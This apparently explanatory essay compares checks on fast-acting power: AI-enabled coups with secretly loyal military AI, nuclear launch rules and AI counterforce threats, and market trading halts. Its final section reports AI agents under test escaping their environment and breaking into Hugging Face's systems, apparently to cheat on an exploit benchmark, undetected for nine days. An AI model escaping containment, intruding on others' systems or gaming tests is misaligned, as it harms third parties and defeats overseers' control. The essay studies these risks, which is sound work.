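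The other worry is that a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves, particularly if accelerated AI research puts one project far ahead. They could use these systems to plan a coup, invent weapons or hack into the army's robots.

Davidson says in the AXRP interview that it could be enough for a plotter to have the secret loyalty of 10 per cent of military AI systems, if the other 90 per cent respond to a constitutional crisis by doing nothing. The soldiers' passivity in Seoul protected the Assembly because Yoon needed them to act. If he had had one small unit willing to clear the chamber by force, the passivity of all the others would have helped him.

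Most of this argument is about obedience. Suppose Yoon had commanded robots that thought and travelled no faster than his soldiers but did whatever he told them. If nobody had held them up on the way, they would have reached the Assembly at 11 p.m., leaving the members 37 minutes to gather and vote, which in fact took them 159 minutes. After the vote, the robots would have stayed until Yoon told them to leave.

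Speed matters more to the planning. Researchers at Forethought expect that advanced AI could do a month's or even a year's worth of human thinking in a day. A president with exclusive use of such a system might have realised that going on television first was a mistake. The advantage could be larger in a slow takeover, in which a leader weakens courts and opponents over several years. Davidson describes these takeovers as long contests of political manoeuvre, and a side that plans much faster could outmanoeuvre its opponents more often.

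If the danger is that one side plans faster, giving the legislature and the opposition equally good AI systems could restore the balance. That would do much less against an obedient army, because even with excellent advice, 151 people could not have crossed Seoul and got past a line of robots in 37 minutes.

### Safeguards and objections

Forethought's authors want developers to train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help with coups or with inserting secret loyalties. Auditors would examine the systems, their training data and the code used in training. Security would have to hold against the company's own executives, and several independent bodies would get access to the best systems. Governments would buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure that no single person directed enough of it to stage a coup. The last two measures would recreate some of what got in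 Yoon's way, since he depended on several separate commands and on a colonel who could refuse a flight. (Requiring a second person's consent before any dangerous action would have a similar effect.)

A leader strong enough to attempt a coup could remove the safeguards first. The paper accepts that this is a real risk. It argues, however, that some safeguards cannot be removed by one person alone, such as terms of service that the developer enforces by technical means, and that leaders may never consider a coup if they see no clear opportunity.

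Another objection is that armies will be too careful to buy robots that might take part in a coup. The authors also expect caution, but they think competition with other countries could overcome it. Their argument depends on AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, when they wrote. They acknowledge wide disagreement about whether and when such AI will arrive, but note that many researchers and industry leaders find it plausible within five or ten years. They think it probable enough to study now.

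Human soldiers are also an imperfect safeguard against illegal orders. When General Chun Doo-hwan extended martial law to the whole of South Korea in May 1980, soldiers closed the Assembly and killed protesters in the city of Gwangju. AI systems that reliably refused illegal orders would have been safer than those soldiers. The paper's proposals are meant to produce such systems, so its argument is against AI that is loyal to one person, not against automation as such.

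But "follow the law" is a difficult instruction to apply during a coup. At 11 p.m. on 3 December 2024, an AI system told to follow the law would have had to weigh a presidential declaration and a military proclamation, which called for suppressing political activity, against a constitution that gave neither of them power over the Assembly. Some military lawyers reached the right answer within hours, but the Supreme Court did not rule on the question until almost two years later. Designing the system to do nothing when the law is unclear might not prevent a coup. In Davidson's example, the coup succeeds when 90 per cent of the army does nothing.

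## Nuclear launch: the two-person rule and forces that can strike back

The South Korean Assembly took 159 minutes to vote down martial law. A missile launched from Russia can reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one launched from a submarine near the coast might take half that time, according to the Congressional Research Service. Nuclear-armed states have faced such missiles for more than sixty years, yet none has attacked another with nuclear weapons. They depend on two checks that don't have to be fast. Nobody below the president can use an American nuclear weapon without a second person's consent, and any attacker must expect retaliation from forces that would survive the attack.

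### Thirty minutes

In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, estimated a timeline for the U.S. response if Russia launched its land-based missiles.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the missiles' exhaust |
| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are that this is an attack |
| 4–9 | Officers notify the president and call whichever advisers they can reach |
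| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, explains the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles, and the warning teams confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president gives an order and proves his identity, and the Pentagon sends the order out |
| 20–22 | Launch crews check the order and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
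| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |
| 35–40 | American submarines begin to launch |

The president has about seven minutes to decide, and five may pass before radar confirms the satellite warning. Other estimates range from two or three minutes to just under ten. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that works to reduce nuclear risks, considers two or three the most a president could hope for. Nobody can recall a missile after launch. If the attack came from a submarine close to the coast, the first warheads could land while the president was still deliberating.

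The schedule is this tight because the land-based missiles sit in fixed silos. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* (2017) explains that Cold War planners wanted to be able to launch them before an attack could destroy them. But the United States received several false warnings during the Cold War, and a president who had acted on one within 30 minutes would have started a nuclear war.

### Where a launch needs two people

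The two-person rule requires two authorized people to consent before anyone can take a dangerous action. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) applied it to handling nuclear weapons, so that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". Each person had to know the work well enough to notice at once if the other did something wrong. Even an opportunity for one person to tamper with a weapon was a violation. A later safety rule (U.S. Air Force, 2024) still requires at least two people for almost any operation involving a nuclear weapon.

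Launch crews work in a similar way. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes how five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles. Both officers in a crew check the order against codes from a locked safe, then turn their keys together. The keys are too far apart for one person to turn both, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*. Turning both keys counts as one vote, and two votes launch the missiles. At least four officers therefore have to take part, but three crews could refuse without preventing the launch. On a submarine, four people reportedly have to take part.

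Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, put the launch process at only two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for those on submarines. The two-person rule requires consent, and any delay is a side effect. If the second launch officer does nothing, the crew has not voted to launch. An officer who needs to think for longer can take more time, so slowness can't make this check fail. Under American merger law, by contrast, companies can usually merge if officials do nothing for 30 days.

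The president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent. Neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order, although officers must refuse it if it is illegal. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead more often to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

President Truman took sole authority over nuclear weapons partly to keep the decision away from his generals. His successors gave commanders back some of that authority when they feared they would not have time to respond. In 1959 Eisenhower approved instructions that let certain commanders use nuclear weapons against a major attack if they could not reach him in time. Until 1968, standing orders also called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. Lyndon Johnson revised these orders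 on the unanimous recommendation of his advisers. According to Knight-Boyle, the last formal arrangement of this kind appears to have ended in 1992, as better communications made it less necessary and officials came to think the risks outweighed the benefits.

Lack of time is a good reason not to require a second person's consent when missiles are already on their way, but a poor one when the president wants to strike first, because then there may be no deadline. Several bills in Congress would restrict first use, but Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, thinks they are unlikely to pass.

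### When two people make the same mistake

Suppose one officer in a thousand would turn a launch key without a valid order. If two officers decide independently, the chance that both would do it is one in a million. But suppose there is also a one-in-ten-thousand chance that a false message will convince them both. The total risk is now about a hundred times higher, and a third officer who reads the same message would hardly reduce it. (The figures are invented.)

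Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly sent a practice launch order as a real one. A second officer gives little protection against such an error if the codes are correct, because both officers check the same message against the same codes. The two-person rule also fails if the two people collude.

Replacing both officers with copies of one AI program would have much the same effect. Copies given the same message would usually reach the same conclusion, so the second consent would add almost nothing. Two different programs would be better, unless both relied on the same faulty satellite.

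### Submarine B-59

The best-known case of a second person preventing a nuclear launch comes from the Cuban Missile Crisis. The Soviet Union had sent four diesel submarines towards Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. The captains had oral instructions to fire it if the Americans attacked and holed their hull, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

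On 27 October 1962 American warships surrounded one of the submarines, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. Under water, these were very hard to tell from real ones. The American government had told Moscow what the signals meant, but the Soviet commanders later said the message had never reached them, though Peace News says that B-59 did receive it. The submarine had been out of contact for two days, its batteries were nearly flat, and the heat inside was unbearable.

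Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio intercept team, said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. In the usual version of the story, Savitsky needed the consent of two other officers, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused and persuaded him to surface.

Later accounts place the most dangerous moment after B-59 surfaced. Two other officers, Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov, agreed that Savitsky had ordered the torpedo prepared while the submarine was submerged, but said he then changed his mind. On the surface, an American plane flew low over the submarine, firing tracer bullets and dropping flares. Savitsky thought he was under attack and called for the torpedo again. Arkhipov, still on the conning tower, saw that an American destroyer was signalling and told Savitsky to stop.

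Accounts differ on how close B-59 came to firing. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines and heard the story from Arkhipov, said a signals officer blocked the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly and his order never reached the torpedo officer. Leonenko said Savitsky reached the control room and gave the order.

It is also unclear whether Arkhipov had a formal veto. According to official Russian accounts cited by National Geographic (2016), the captain needed a direct order from Moscow. In his only known public account, given in 1997 and translated by the National Security Archive (2022), Arkhipov described a captain blinded by searchlights who could have dived and fired without thinking. He left out his own role and avoided discussing the nuclear torpedo, so the account does not show whether he had a veto.

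If the usual version is right, the requirement for consent worked as intended, because Arkhipov had the same poor information as Savitsky and judged it differently. In the later versions, he helped mainly because he had seen something from the tower that Savitsky had missed. He was also the brigade's chief of staff and outranked Savitsky, which must have made it easier to object, but he could be aboard only one of the four submarines. Two copies of one program would not have provided a separate judgement, and if they shared sensors, neither would have seen anything the other missed.

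### Forces that can wait

The two-person rule does not stop a government that has decided to attack. Deterring such a government depends on its opponent's second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still respond with a devastating one. For this, the United States relies mainly on submarines, which can stay hidden underwater for months.

In Blair's timeline, the submarines start launching after Russian warheads begin to land. They could just as well wait until the next day, because the attack on the silos would not have hit them. Dumbacher notes that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launching while under attack. An attacker therefore gains little from being fast. The generals of July 1914, by contrast, expected to lose ground for every day they waited.

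Defenders of the quick option reply that a president who has it can still choose to wait. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization that advises the Pentagon, adds that waiting may sometimes make things worse, for example if the enemy can destroy the command system. Submarines may survive for weeks, but their crews need a valid order from someone still alive and able to reach them. The United States keeps airborne command posts for this reason, and one is always ready to take off within minutes.

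The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, known as Dead Hand, to help ensure retaliation if an attack crippled its command. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) quotes two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automated system based on AI because newer weapons leave so little time to respond. Such a system would make retaliation more certain after a real attack, but could also start a war after a false alarm. A force that can wait to retaliate avoids this trade-off as long as its command survives.

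### How late punishment can come

A retaliatory check can be slow, but there is a limit to how slow. Suppose an actor gains *g* a year by breaking a rule. After *L* years others punish it, and from then on it loses *l* a year for good. It discounts future years at a rate *r*. Added up over time, its gains and losses are worth:

gains = g × (1 − exp(−rL)) / r

losses = l × exp(−rL) / r

Punishment deters the actor if the losses are at least as large as the gains. Multiplying both by r × exp(rL) and rearranging gives:

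exp(rL) ≤ 1 + l/g

With a discount rate of 10 per cent and losses twice as large as the gains, the right-hand side is 3, and punishment still deters if it comes within about 11 years. If the gains come ten times faster and the yearly loss stays the same, the right-hand side falls to 1.2 and the limit to about 1.8 years. A court that takes five years would deter the slower actor but not the faster one. Making the penalty ten times as heavy would offset the delay by restoring the 11-year limit.

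This assumes that whoever does the punishing will survive and still be able to act. If the chance of that is only *q*, and the actor otherwise keeps its gains for good, the condition becomes:

exp(rL) ≤ q × (1 + l/g)

In the original example, a survival chance of one half cuts the limit from 11 years to about 4. If the chance is below one third, even immediate punishment would not be enough.

Nuclear retaliation is an extreme case because the losses would be so large. If the losses were a thousand times the gains, even a 1 per cent chance of retaliation would deter an attacker that weighed expected losses against expected gains, and a delay of some days before retaliation would make no difference. Such an attacker would strike only if it were almost certain of destroying or disabling everything that could strike back.

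### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in November 2025, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, discuss whether AI could give an attacker that certainty. AI might help find and destroy all of a rival's weapons at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or improve missile defences enough to stop any missiles that survived.

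Submarines are probably the hardest weapons to find. They move through tens of millions of square miles of ocean, radar barely penetrates seawater, and engineers design them to be quieter than the background noise. AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors and direct underwater drones, but the defender could respond with jamming and decoys, including recordings of submarines played through underwater speakers. Winter-Levy says one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one submarine could ruin the attack. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez examined quantum sensors, satellites, acoustics and AI, and found that only AI analysis of passive sonar offers a real, though incremental, improvement in detection. He sees no meaningful near-term threat to submarines that are currently hard to find.

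Missiles on trucks are more exposed. Intelligence agencies already have more satellite images than their analysts can study, and finding a launcher in those images is the kind of task AI does well. The defender can still use netting, decoy vehicles and faster trucks, none of which requires advanced technology.

The command networks may be the weakest point. According to commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, an attacker can't directly hack the weapons, because they are not on a network, but might be able to hack the systems that transmit launch orders. Still, an attacker could not rehearse against the real network, so it would be hard to be confident that the attack would work.

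Pimpale (2026) is more worried, and argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could make a disarming first strike possible. In a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he considers what a country could build if AI accelerated its research. A country that could destroy every other arsenal without suffering unacceptable damage would have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. Pimpale's argument is compatible with Sanchez's findings, since Sanchez assesses near-term technologies and Pimpale considers what much faster research might produce.

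Deterrence therefore depends heavily on whether the defender can adapt in time. A submarine's crew can wait before retaliating, but its designers have to respond before a rival learns how to find it. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, the newest American type, began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. If AI compressed decades of research into a few years, a rival could find and exploit a weakness before the defender could replace the vulnerable systems.

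The defender might not notice the weakness either. Winter-Levy observes that others would see a country filling the ocean with sensors, but might not see it using AI to get more out of data it already had. The attacker faces delays too, because armed forces take a long time to test new technology and rewrite their plans, especially for an attack that must work the first time.

Winter-Levy also doubts that a state able to disarm its rivals would necessarily do so, because the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had the bomb. This is weak evidence of restraint, at least for the early years of that monopoly. Knight-Boyle records that the United States had only 13 bombs in 1947, and that in 1948 a single bomber could need up to five days to take off.

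Fear of a disarming strike would be dangerous even if no such strike were possible. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that governments worried about losing their weapons would move towards hair-trigger alert and take ambiguous signs of an attack more seriously. If they did, deterrence would again depend on how much time each side had to react.

### Commitments on human control

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, interviewed in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), call the agreement a valuable first step. India told a United Nations committee in October 2026 that it supports the same principle, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

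Nuclear-armed states have been less willing to accept wider rules. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly called for exclusive human control over nuclear command systems, but no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution, according to Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*. The same article, citing the South China Morning Post, says the United States, China and Russia discussed an agreement on launch decisions at a November 2026 summit in Shenzhen.

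A promise that a human will decide still allows AI to shape what that human believes. Dumbacher, who worked on the 2024 commitment, thinks the main danger is AI feeding false information into intelligence or command systems. A president with seven minutes and one AI-generated assessment would be much like a second launch officer reading the same false message as the first. Other governments would also struggle to verify limits on such systems, because the satellites they use to count missile silos can't inspect software.

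## Financial markets: the 2010 Flash Crash and automatic trading halts

The fastest trading programs send and cancel orders in well under a thousandth of a second. Nobody can follow trading at that speed, whereas a president with seven minutes to judge a missile warning can at least follow what is happening. Exchanges and regulators have supervised such programs for about two decades, longer than anyone else has had to restrain anything that acts thousands of times faster than people.

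The two best-known failures, in 2010 and 2012, were accidents rather than attempts to take over a market. But exchange computers recorded both to a fraction of a second, so the timing of each attempt to stop them is unusually clear.

### 6 May 2010

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors buy and sell it to bet on the whole market or to protect themselves against a fall. All trading in it goes through the computers of one exchange operator, CME Group in Chicago.

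Share prices had been falling all day because of the Greek debt crisis. At 2.32 p.m. in New York, a fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it owned. Press reports widely identified the seller as Waddell & Reed of Kansas, according to CNNMoney (2010).

The company used a program to make the sale. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff of the two American market regulators, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructs what followed. The program was set to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded across the market in the previous minute, regardless of price.

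| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2.32 p.m. | The fund company's program starts selling |
| 2.41–2.44 p.m. | High-frequency traders, who had been buying, start selling too. The E-mini falls about 3 per cent |
| 2.45.13–2.45.27 p.m. | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to what they hold. The price falls another 1.7 per cent |
| 2.45.28 p.m. | The exchange's system halts trading in the E-mini |
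| 2.45.33 p.m. | Trading resumes, and the price soon begins to recover |
| 2.45–3.00 p.m. | Some individual shares trade at absurd prices |
| About 3.00 p.m. | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and try to hold little at any time. That afternoon they sold many of the contracts to one another within seconds, which increased trading volume without bringing in new buyers. If a thousand contracts change hands ten times, they count as ten thousand contracts of volume, and a program set to sell 9 per cent of volume will sell 900 more instead of 90. The fund company sold its 75,000 contracts in twenty minutes, though an earlier sale of the same size had taken it over five hours.

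Duffy (2010), then CME Group's executive chairman, described the last moments of the fall to a Senate committee. The price dropped 12.75 points, a little over 1 per cent, in about half a second, on sales of only 1,100 contracts. This triggered Stop Logic, a safeguard that halts trading if a chain of automatic sell orders is about to push the price outside a set range. For five seconds traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange did not execute them. More buyers appeared, and the rebound began with this pause, according to staff slides from SEC and CFTC (2010).

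Individual shares had no such pause. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop if prices moved too far, so that staff could check the data. Each firm that stopped also withdrew its offers to buy. Some sell orders then met only placeholder bids that nobody had expected to use, and a few shares in large companies sold for a cent. The Chicago pause had stopped buyers and sellers together, but the firms that withdrew one by one left the remaining sellers with nobody to trade with.

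After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those at 2.40 p.m., which came to more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. They chose the cut-off after the event, so traders could not have known during the crash that a purchase at a 55 per cent discount would stand but one at 65 per cent would be cancelled. The regulators' staff found that uncertainty about which trades would stand had made firms less willing to buy during the crash.

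### The dispute over the cause

The regulators' staff began their account of the crash with the large sale. CME Group (2010) objected that the 75,000 contracts made up 1.3 per cent of that day's E-mini trading and that the seller had sold more than half of them while the price was rising. The regulators' own figures are consistent with the second point, since the program had sold only about 35,000 contracts before the halt. A program with a small share of total volume can still do harm if much of that volume comes from traders passing the same contracts back and forth. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that "there was no one culprit".

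In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in west London, with contributing to the crash. He had placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel, which made it look as though many people wanted to sell. He pleaded guilty to this practice, called spoofing, in 2016. But he had withdrawn his largest block of orders by about 2.40 p.m., just before the steepest part of the fall, so it is uncertain how much he contributed to the crash.

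The halt worked without anyone having to determine who had caused the price to move. Prosecutors took almost five years to charge Sarao, but the price movement alone triggered Stop Logic.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. In late July 2012 it installed new software on the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed one of them. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had not used since 2003. The new software reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on.

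Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the system and did not retest Power Peg. When the market opened at 9.30 a.m. on 1 August, the eighth server therefore began sending orders without stopping.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that Knight's program made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Closing these positions cost it more than $460 million. Knight needed emergency money from investors within days and merged with a competitor the following year.

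Knight had more trouble stopping the error than noticing it. Its system sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning a Power Peg error before the market opened, the first at about 8.01 a.m., though nobody treated such messages as alarms. Senior employees saw a large position building up as soon as trading began. But Knight had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers searched for the fault while the orders continued. They guessed wrong and removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began to run Power Peg too.

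In terms of the reaction-time condition, Knight was slow to decide. It could have made that decision in advance, and had partly done so by setting a $2 million limit on the account where the shares piled up. But the limit was not connected to anything that could stop an order. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic cut-off at the limit would probably have ended the episode within a few seconds.

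The SEC also thought that a simple check by a second technician could have prevented it. Like the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, that safeguard works before events start moving quickly.

### Halts, price bands and speed bumps

Merger law makes companies wait so that officials have time to review the deal, and trading halts make trading programs wait so that people have time to react. American exchanges use three kinds of delay.

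The largest automatic halt is the market-wide circuit breaker, which stops trading in all American shares when the S&P 500 falls by a preset amount from the previous day's close. A fall of 7 or 13 per cent stops trading for 15 minutes. Each of these two halts can happen only once a day, and neither applies from 3.25 p.m. onwards, shortly before the market closes. A fall of 20 per cent at any time ends trading for the day.

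Exchanges first adopted circuit breakers in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. In 2010 these halted trading only if the Dow Jones index fell by at least 10 per cent. On 6 May it was down about 9 per cent at its worst, so they did not trigger. According to IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), there was a consensus afterwards that a halt would have been better, which led to the present, lower thresholds.

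Exchanges now use price bands for single shares, which block trades too far above or below the share's average price over the last five minutes. For most large companies the limit is 5 per cent, so their shares could not suddenly sell for a cent. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

The shortest delay is the speed bump. The stock exchange IEX sends every incoming order through 38 miles of coiled fibre-optic cable, which delays it by 350 millionths of a second. This gives the exchange time to update its own prices before a fast trader can take advantage of an old one, but it would have made no difference to a fall that took half a second. In 2015 the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a stronger version that would replace continuous trading with auctions held, for example, every tenth of a second,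 so that arriving a thousandth of a second earlier would rarely matter.

### Why the trigger has to be automatic

Nobody at CME Group could have ordered the halt of 6 May 2010 in time. A person takes about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, and would take far longer to judge whether a price was wrong. On 16 March 2020 the S&P 500 fell past the 7 per cent threshold for a trading halt one second after the market opened.

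An automatic trigger lets exchanges and regulators agree on the conditions for a halt before a crash begins. They spent about two years arguing over the present thresholds, and had time to do so because no crash was in progress. When one comes, the system only has to compare two numbers. A preset trigger also lets traders know in advance what will happen, and protects the exchange from objections by large customers who would lose money in a halt.

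A fifteen-minute halt gives people at a firm time to find out whether the news is real, raise money and decide what to buy. The five-second pause was too short for that, but it was ten times as long as the half-second plunge that triggered it, and the programs still running could use the time to send in new orders.

### March 2020 and January 2016

The present American circuit breakers stopped the market on four days in March 2020, when fears about the coronavirus led investors to sell shares.

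| Date | Time of halt | S&P 500 at the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9.34.13 a.m. | Down 7.6 per cent |
| 12 March | 9.35.44 a.m. | Down 9.5 per cent |
| 16 March | 9.30.01 a.m. | Down 12 per cent |
| 18 March | 12.56.17 p.m. | Down 5.2 per cent |

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts had calmed trading and done no harm. The exchanges and the brokers' regulator wrote it, with advice from large trading firms, so they were assessing their own work. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices were more volatile just after trading resumed, but that people also bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest. On balance, it favours the halts.

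The main worry about circuit breakers is that they cause the panic selling they are meant to prevent. If trading will stop when the market has fallen 7 per cent, anyone afraid of being stuck with shares has a reason to sell at 6 per cent. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models it and finds that prices become much more volatile close to the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. Russia and Germany had a similar incentive to act early in July 1914, when each feared what would happen if it moved second.

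Researchers disagree about whether this happened in March 2020. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the threshold. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, found that traders held back just before the halts. The timing of the halts slightly supports the federation's finding. On the three days when the halt came within six minutes of the opening, E-mini futures had already fallen overnight to the limit their own rules allowed, so share prices would have dropped quickly at the opening even without a circuit breaker.

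China had a much worse experience with automatic halts. On 1 January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute halt if its main share index moved 5 per cent and a halt for the rest of the day if it moved 7 per cent. The index triggered both halts on 4 January, the first trading day of the year, and again on 7 January, when the market was open for only about a quarter of an hour in total. The authorities suspended the system from 8 January.

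The usual explanation is that investors rushed to sell before the second halt could trap them. The two thresholds were only 2 percentage points apart, compared with 6 in the United States, so anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to hurry. Kim, Suardi and Zhao find in *Unintended Consequences of Market-Wide Circuit Breakers in China* that the halts failed to steady the market and increased speculation. Hui Chen, who helped develop the model of the magnet effect, told MIT Sloan that the Chinese experiment was clearly not a success, but asked whether a different design might have worked.

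However, *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* looks at trading within each day and finds no magnet effect between the two thresholds. Investors also had other reasons to sell that week, including a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. A rush to sell before trading stopped is still the likelier reason the market's losses grew so quickly from 5 to 7 per cent, but two days of trading aren't enough to prove it.

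### Online sellers that reprice at different speeds

Exchanges try to prevent speed from causing damage in a crisis. Unequal speed can also affect ordinary competition. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2019) measured this effect using about 3.6 million hourly prices, which they recorded for seven brands of allergy medicine at five large American online retailers from April 2018 to October 2019.

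Two of the retailers, A and B, could change prices within an hour. Retailer C changed them once a day, early in the morning, and D and E once a week, just after midnight on Sunday. When D changed the price of a product, A changed its own price for that product 13 per cent more often than usual over the next three days, and B 34 per cent more often. These increases did not appear before D's change, so A and B were probably reacting to it.

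The faster sellers were cheaper. For identical products, C charged about 10 per cent more than A, D about 28 per cent more and E about 33 per cent more. Brown and MacKay argue that speed still raises everyone's prices, including those of the fast sellers.

A price cut pays because it wins customers before rivals can match it. If a rival will respond within the hour, a seller that must keep its price for a week gains little by cutting it. In their model, the slow seller chooses its price to maximize:

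(1 − α) × profit at the rival's current price + α × profit after the rival has responded

If customers arrive evenly, α is the share of the week left after the rival's first chance to respond. It is zero when both sellers set prices weekly at the same moment. If the rival can reprice daily, α is 6/7, and the slow seller cares mostly about how the rival will respond.

In an invented example, two sellers have no costs, and each sells 30 packs, minus one for every dollar of its own price, plus half a pack for every dollar of its rival's. If they set prices at the same time, both charge $20 and earn $400. If one can respond almost at once to the other's price, the slow seller does best to charge $21.43, and the fast one then charges $20.36. The difference in speed raises the slow seller's profit to about $402 and the fast one's to about $414, and customers pay higher prices to both.

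Brown and MacKay estimate that the five retailers' prices were 5 per cent higher on average, and their profits 10 per cent higher, than if all five had set prices at the same time. These estimates come from a simulation, so they are much less certain than the measured differences in speed. The price gaps could also have other causes. Shipping costs do not seem to explain them, but the slower retailers may have had customers who cared less about price.

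Sellers can buy fast reactions cheaply. In a letter to the British competition authority, MacKay and Brown cite a service that responds to competitors within 90 seconds for $249 a month, or hourly for $79. But prices might not fall if every seller bought the faster version. In the model, sellers whose programs all respond to one another can end up charging as much as a cartel without ever agreeing to. This is an exception to the idea that speeding everyone up equally leaves checks as strong as before, because when rivals restrain each other by undercutting, the restraint depends on their being a little slow to react.

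### What made the halts possible

CME Group could halt trading in the E-mini because every trade had to pass through its computers. More than 250 firms were trading the contract in the hour of the crash, and the exchange did not need consent from any of them.

Share trading was harder to halt even within one country, because shares trade on many exchanges at once. On 6 May the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a growing number of shares under its own rules, but brokers could send their orders elsewhere. CME Group therefore asked regulators to impose the same limits on all markets. Exchanges also need to reopen at the same time, since traders on one that reopens early can act while traders elsewhere still have to wait. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found significant differences in when exchanges reopened in March 2020.

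Mistakes in a market are also fairly easy to undo. In 2010 buyers and sellers had three business days to exchange money and shares, so the exchanges could cancel the worst trades before anyone had paid. But the New York Stock Exchange cancelled Knight's trades in only six stocks, because the prices of the others had not moved far enough to allow cancellation under rules adopted after the Flash Crash.

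Above all, everyone in a market can see the same price, which makes it a simple trigger for a trading halt. No comparable number measures how close a company or a government is to becoming too powerful to stop.

A government can make rivals act on a common schedule without an exchange if it has authority over all of them. Western Australia makes petrol stations announce their prices the afternoon before and keep them for 24 hours, so no station can respond to a rival's price the same day. David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos found that stations in Perth still learned to raise prices together. No operator has authority over actors in different countries that run programs on their own computers, which is one reason a pause in AI development would be much harder to arrange than a pause in trading.

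## AI agents in 2026: how long unauthorized actions went unnoticed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI took nine days to find out that its own agents had done it. It had no preset trigger to stop them automatically. During the Flash Crash, CME Group's computers could halt trading automatically because the exchange had decided in advance which price movement should stop it.

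AI agents are programs that carry out tasks independently on a user's behalf, whereas chatbots respond to questions and instructions, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). An agent can run commands on a computer, search online and keep trying new approaches without anyone approving each step.

The agents seem to have broken in only to get a passing score on a test, so there is no good reason to call it a bid for power. But computers logged many of their actions to the minute, which makes it possible to separate the delays caused by the agents' speed from those that people could have avoided.

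### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for download. OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit security flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure everything the models could do.

The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Some of these are probably impossible by mistake. Agents that could not solve their task looked for ways to cheat.

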